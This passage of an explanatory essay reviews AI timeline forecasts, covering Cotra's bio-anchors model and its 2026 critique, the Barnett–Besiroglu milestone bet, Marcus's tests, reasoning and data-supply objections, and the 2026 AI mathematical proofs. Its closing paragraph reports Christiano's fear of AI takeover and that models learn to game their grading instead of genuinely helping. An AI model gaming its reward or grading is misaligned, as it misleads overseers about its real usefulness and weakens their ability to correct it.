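One commenter doubted that automating AI researchers would speed up progress many times over. New records usually come from large-scale experiments, which need compute as well as people. The advances on MATH and MMLU that had impressed Cotra mostly combined fairly simple techniques with a lot of compute. Researchers working ten times as fast would still have to wait for the same chips. This is probably the most serious objection, because Cotra's main reason for a shorter timeline depends on research labour being the bottleneck.

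Others looked at the shape of the forecast, which rose 3.75 points a year from 35% in 2036 to 50% in 2040, then only one point a year to 60% in 2050. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, the forecast gave it just a 20% chance of arriving in the next decade, which one commenter thought was far too low. Cotra replied that a short period of high probability could make sense because spending on AI was rising fast from a low base. If that spending had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. The commenter agreed that spending would slow, but pointed out that she would have to be very sure it would slow around 2040, because allowing for other dates smooths out the drop. Cotra accepted that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them for longer.

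Another commenter asked about regulation. Governments control human cloning and nuclear power, and chip factories are few and easy to find. Cotra's 2020 report had not modelled outside events that might halt AI research, so her dates apply only if nobody intervenes. If a government delayed AI by twenty years, the forecast would look wrong even if all its technical inputs were right.

### The 2026 dispute over bio anchors

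By 2026 the original median of about 2050 looked too late to most people who followed the subject. Alexander mainly blamed Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Using John Crox's comparison of her forecast with Epoch AI's data, he found that she had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. But better methods had been cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factof about 3 a year, while she had assumed about 1.3. Together with a smaller error on the amount of compute, this meant that effective compute, which counts both the amount and how well developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In the simple formula above, the higher rate cuts the wait from 22 years to 12, which gives 2032. Crox put the corrected rates into Davidson's fuller model and got 2030.

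Cotra had said in 2020 that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source, a study by Hernandez and Brown, found that an image-recognition network from 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She lengthened this to about 30 months because she thought improvement would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander cites later research suggesting the reverse, since researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy tasks. Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error, because even a halving every 16 months is a factor of only about 1.7 a year, which would still have made her estimate far too low.

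Cotra could have caught this in 2022, when a commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years. The commenter cited newer data from Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, suggesting that it doubled every year. Cotra's update allowed for more investment to speed up research but did not simply raise the starting rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress, and warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the 2026 median.

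A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that the forecast had a more basic flaw. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give a total error of less than fivefold. They fail if one guess has nothing to do with the truth, and averaging it with others does not help. The reply's example was the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. The reply questioned why anyone should trust that anchor when the same process had produced the evolution anchor.

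They also disagree about whether AI has changed direction since 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had argued that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant before 2050. Alexander thinks none has appeared. The LessWrong writer thinks reasoning models count as one, and notes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

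Alexander is right about the trends, which people can now measure. But the corrected date of 2030 also depends on Cotra's estimate of the compute required, which nobody can check until somebody trains a transformative model. The LessWrong writer treats Yudkowsky as having won, which is premature because transformative AI has not arrived.

### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra kept moving her dates closer. In a November 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. She later gave a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than transformative AI.

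In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. At the time she thought progress without them would "basically grind to a halt". She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field. By March she had joined METR, a group that measures what AI can do, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she judged her January forecasts for software far too conservative.

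In *Hurtling through 2026*, written in August, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead in mathematics but not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She did not think the faster progress should automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Still, she wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, "really could be this year".

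Of Cotra's recent forecasts, the one furthest in the future is for self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. It would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), she wrote that such AI would more likely than not exist within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, mainly because robots have taken so long to become cheap and reliable. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone, so her median for transformative AI is presumably now earlier than 2036.

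### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Cotra's 2022 standard was AI that makes AI progress many times faster, but forecasters in 2026 saw a much smaller effect. In February 2026, Alexander thought AI self-improvement had barely begun to matter.

Others already allowed for some acceleration. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research expected AI progress to be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. It estimated that AI could handle easy-to-check software tasks about 20 times longer than those it could handle on METR's tests. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also used evidence of AI's help to researchers, but this shortened its timelines only slightly.

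## The sceptics' objections and their bet

In April 2022, five months before porby's essay, a LessWrong user posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. After reading one week's new papers, including the one on PaLM, the user gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in 3 to 7 years. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of the research on AI risk. The user urged EA's leaders to switch to a short-timelines strategy and campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

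By 10 April the author had retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived". One commenter had warned that frightened governments would rush out poorly targeted bans, and the author no longer wanted to raise an alarm. The main reason for alarm had been the prospect of AGI quickly improving itself, and the author also doubted that AGI built this way would do so. But they did not change their probability for AGI, so the forecast still stands and runs until April 2029.

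### The bet and its seven milestones

Two other LessWrong writers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought the 30% figure was much too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) listed seven milestones. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their own favour.

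| Milestone | By 1 January 2026 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU | Unclear: averages were well above 80%, but the bet required it on each of the 57 tasks | Unclear |
| A training run of over 10^30 FLOPs, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear: public estimates for the largest runs were in the hundreds of millions of dollars | Probably yes, on cost |
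| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 | Yes |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | No well-known score this high; developers had moved to newer tests | No well-known score |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 | Yes |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | No | No demonstration that clearly qualifies |
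| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No | No published figures that clearly qualify |

Two milestones were enough for the sceptics to lose both bets, but they might have won the 2026 bet on a technicality if MATH had not counted. The rules excluded any result where test questions had leaked into the training data, and a commenter later cited evidence that this had happened with MATH. Models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in its problems. Another commenter answered that the original numbers are often chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so changing them makes the problems harder for people too.

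### Whether the bet contradicted the forecast

Only two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. If p is the chance that at least two milestones happen by 2030, Helm-Burger breaks even when

p × $500 = (1 − p) × $1,500

which gives p = 75%. Several commenters complained that this didn't contradict the original post at all. Its author had given dangerous AI a probability of just over 30%, and somebody could agree with that, give the milestones 60%, and sensibly refuse the bet.

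Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He also pointed to the even-odds bet on 2026. The critics seem to be right on this point, because "much more than 30%" need not mean 75%, and the 2026 deadline came only about nine months into a window that runs until 2029.

The bet was also a poor investment for people who expected a catastrophe. Helm-Burger's side stood to gain 33% over nearly eight years, less than an index fund might return, and the money would be worth little if the world was ending. Commenters pointed to an arrangement between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky that partly solves this problem by having the sceptic pay at once and the believer pay back more if the world survives. Few people took Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, but given its terms, that is weak evidence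 about how many believed in short timelines.

### Barnett's concession

Barnett's confidence fell after Minerva beat the forecasts on MATH. He downloaded the dataset and found that many of the problems needed only routine calculation. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made MATH look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model than the best available. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even points for his side of each bet, mostly because MATH now looked easy to him. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline.

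In a retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind nearly every milestone, though he still thought he had been right about the one involving dishes. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so 80% was less impressive than he had thought. The compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and that trend alone would have led to a billion-dollar run in time for the bet. Programs could pass all of APPS's tests without being correct. Most drivers cover more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla milestone was easier to meet than he had intended.

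One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the fire-alarm forecast, since the bet had been meant to test it. Barnett disagreed, because doing well on benchmarks is different from changing the world. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the most likely date for that transformation was around 2034, but his median was later because regulation, war and other delays could push it back by many years.

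This defence is fair, because Barnett expected the milestones to come before AGI. Their absence would therefore have counted more strongly against short timelines than their arrival counts in favour. Losing the bet does show that he had underrated language models, and he changed his forecast dates accordingly.

The fire-alarm post's author suggested in the comments that AI could become extremely good at software engineering while its grasp of the physical world stayed much as it was in 2022, because driving and handling objects need abilities that have little to do with symbols. The results followed this pattern. The two milestones that models clearly reached were both in mathematics, while the robot and driving milestones lagged behind.

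### Whether the models really reason

Some sceptics doubted that high scores reflected reasoning at all. A deep-learning practitioner who commented on porby's essay cited *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave facts and rules, such as "Alice is smart" and "if smart, evil", and BERT had to judge whether a further statement followed. They first proved that some setting of BERT's parameters would solve every puzzle in the set, so any failure would be a failure to learn.

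Zhang and colleagues generated the puzzles in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In the second, they assigned the answers and then picked rules that fitted them. Either method could produce any puzzle in the set. On the hardest puzzles, which took six steps, a BERT model trained on the first kind scored 95.5% on new puzzles of that kind but only 57.3% on the second kind, where guessing would get about half right. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the second method, the score on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%.

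The network had learned shortcuts. For example, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have a provable answer, so counting the rules helps with guessing. Zhang and colleagues argued that logic problems contain countless such patterns and that nobody could remove them all from the training data. If large language models work the same way, their benchmark scores could keep rising without any progress towards AI that can handle unfamiliar problems.

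Another commenter similarly told porby that models with over 500 billion parameters still couldn't add two-digit numbers with complete reliability. porby took this, like the failure at long division, as a sign that contest problems need less intelligence than people had supposed. porby also asked why shallow methods should reach their limit exactly at the level of the best models of 2022. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had projected that, on existing trends, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, but Minerva scored over 50% with 5.4 × 10^11.

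porby's reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't answer the experiment, because a high score on familiar kinds of problem is just what BERT achieved. One of the replies to porby compared MATH to chess, where even a bad program beats most people because most people have never studied the game.

Researchers were still arguing in July 2026 about whether models reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written working with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Kambhampati thinks reasoning models mostly retrieve approximate matches from their training data, and that the written "thoughts" help the way mumbling can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the findings of an earlier critical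 study by Apple as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. Kambhampati's finding is a good reason not to read the written working as a record of how a model got its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't reason, because reasoning could happen in the network without appearing in the text.

### Marcus's five tests

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that current methods fail on rare events. Everyday situations supply plenty of training data and make AI look better than it is, while unusual ones supply little. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, written in mid-2022, offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist in 2029. Marcus proposed five tests that AI would fail:

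- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including what the text only implies;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose the bet if AI passed three of the tests. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to pass all three, which he called a clarification.

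Nobody had settled the tests by December 2026. The novel and proof tests look closest to being passed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts on LessWrong, judged that AI could perhaps pass a similar reading test by the end of 2025. Large parts of mathematics now exist in checkable form, though "any proof" is a broad demand. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen looks furthest from being achieved, and the words "reliably" and "bug-free" make the coding test hard even for good programmers. But Marcus could lose the bet even if AI never passes the cooking test, because it needs to pass only three of the five. An old snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page showed forecasts giving AI a 96% chance of passing more than two of the tests before 2030.

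Marcus has a second bet, with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, on a harder set of ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out the terms: Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes Marcus as writing in 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 add

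In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that models from Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The title plays on "stochastic parrots", an old name for language models that merely imitate text.

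*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky thought the proof mattered more than the year's other results because people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so AI could not simply have solved whichever famous problem happened to suit it.

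These results seriously weaken the shallow-reasoning objection, at least as a forecast. BERT could guess the answer to a yes-or-no puzzle from the number of rules, but guessing can't produce a proof, because every line has to follow from earlier ones. Even if the models found the proof with something less than real reasoning, that was enough to solve a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859.

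A proof checker also makes mathematics unusually easy for AI, because a system can try many times, discard whatever fails and train on whatever passes. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do in law or management, where nothing checks the work automatically. But Bubeck says OpenAI's model solved the Erdős problem without the proof checker Lean.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months, which he argued AGI would not have needed. That is a good argument against saying that AGI has arrived, but a weak one for long timelines, because those depend on how quickly the need for guidance is shrinking. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, objected that a proof should give people insight and that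 this one doesn't. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics, so even if they are right, it doesn't change a forecast of AI's abilities.

### Whether the text would run out

The other major objection was that developers would run out of training text, the scarce input after the Chinchilla result. One of porby's commenters estimated that about 3 trillion tokens were publicly available and some trillions more were in private systems. PaLM had already used 780 billion. The commenter concluded that existing methods were nearly exhausted and that AI would need a new approach, which might have to wait decades for new kinds of computer.

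porby answered that hardly anyone had worked on the problem, because until the Chinchilla paper nobody had needed to. Developers could transcribe all of YouTube, train on images and video, filter out unhelpful text, get more from each document, or spend a few billion dollars on new material. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby turned this into a test, asking whether the field in 2025 would see datasets as "a blocker with no promising workarounds or solutions in sight".

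The expected limit on training data did not hold. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, five times the commenter's estimate of the public supply. Reasoning models could then improve without more human writing, by producing their own attempts at problems and learning from the ones that succeeded.

The commenter was partly right about the older method. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said the supply of data for it had peaked, because there is only one internet. The main workaround depends on problems with checkable answers, which Kambhampati uses to explain why reasoning models have improved so steadily at code and mathematics. A shortage of good training signals could therefore still slow AI in other kinds of work, even though the shortage of text did not stop it.

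### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction. The definition is demanding, since falling short in a single occupation would delay the date. The forecasts also assume that such AI arrives this century, and they would be later without that assumption. But the institute collected the answers in April and May, before nearly all of the year's mathematical results.

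In 2023, Ege Erdil expected AI that could do almost all remote jobs to be 40 years away. His median estimate for full automation is now 2040. Erdil was the doubter in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, but he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. That probability is not far below the one that caused such alarm in April 2022.

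Patel changed his own view that month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had mastered mathematics so quickly. This inference depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. Much of it is, because a program runs or fails and a model's score goes up or down, but large experiments also need computing power and time that proofs mostly don't.

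Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, gave the most urgent warning. According to Forbes Australia's November 2026 report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping, and that they are learning to game the grading. A high risk can be below 50%, so the three years can't be read as a median date. They end in November 2029, seven months after the window in the retracted fire-alarm post ends.
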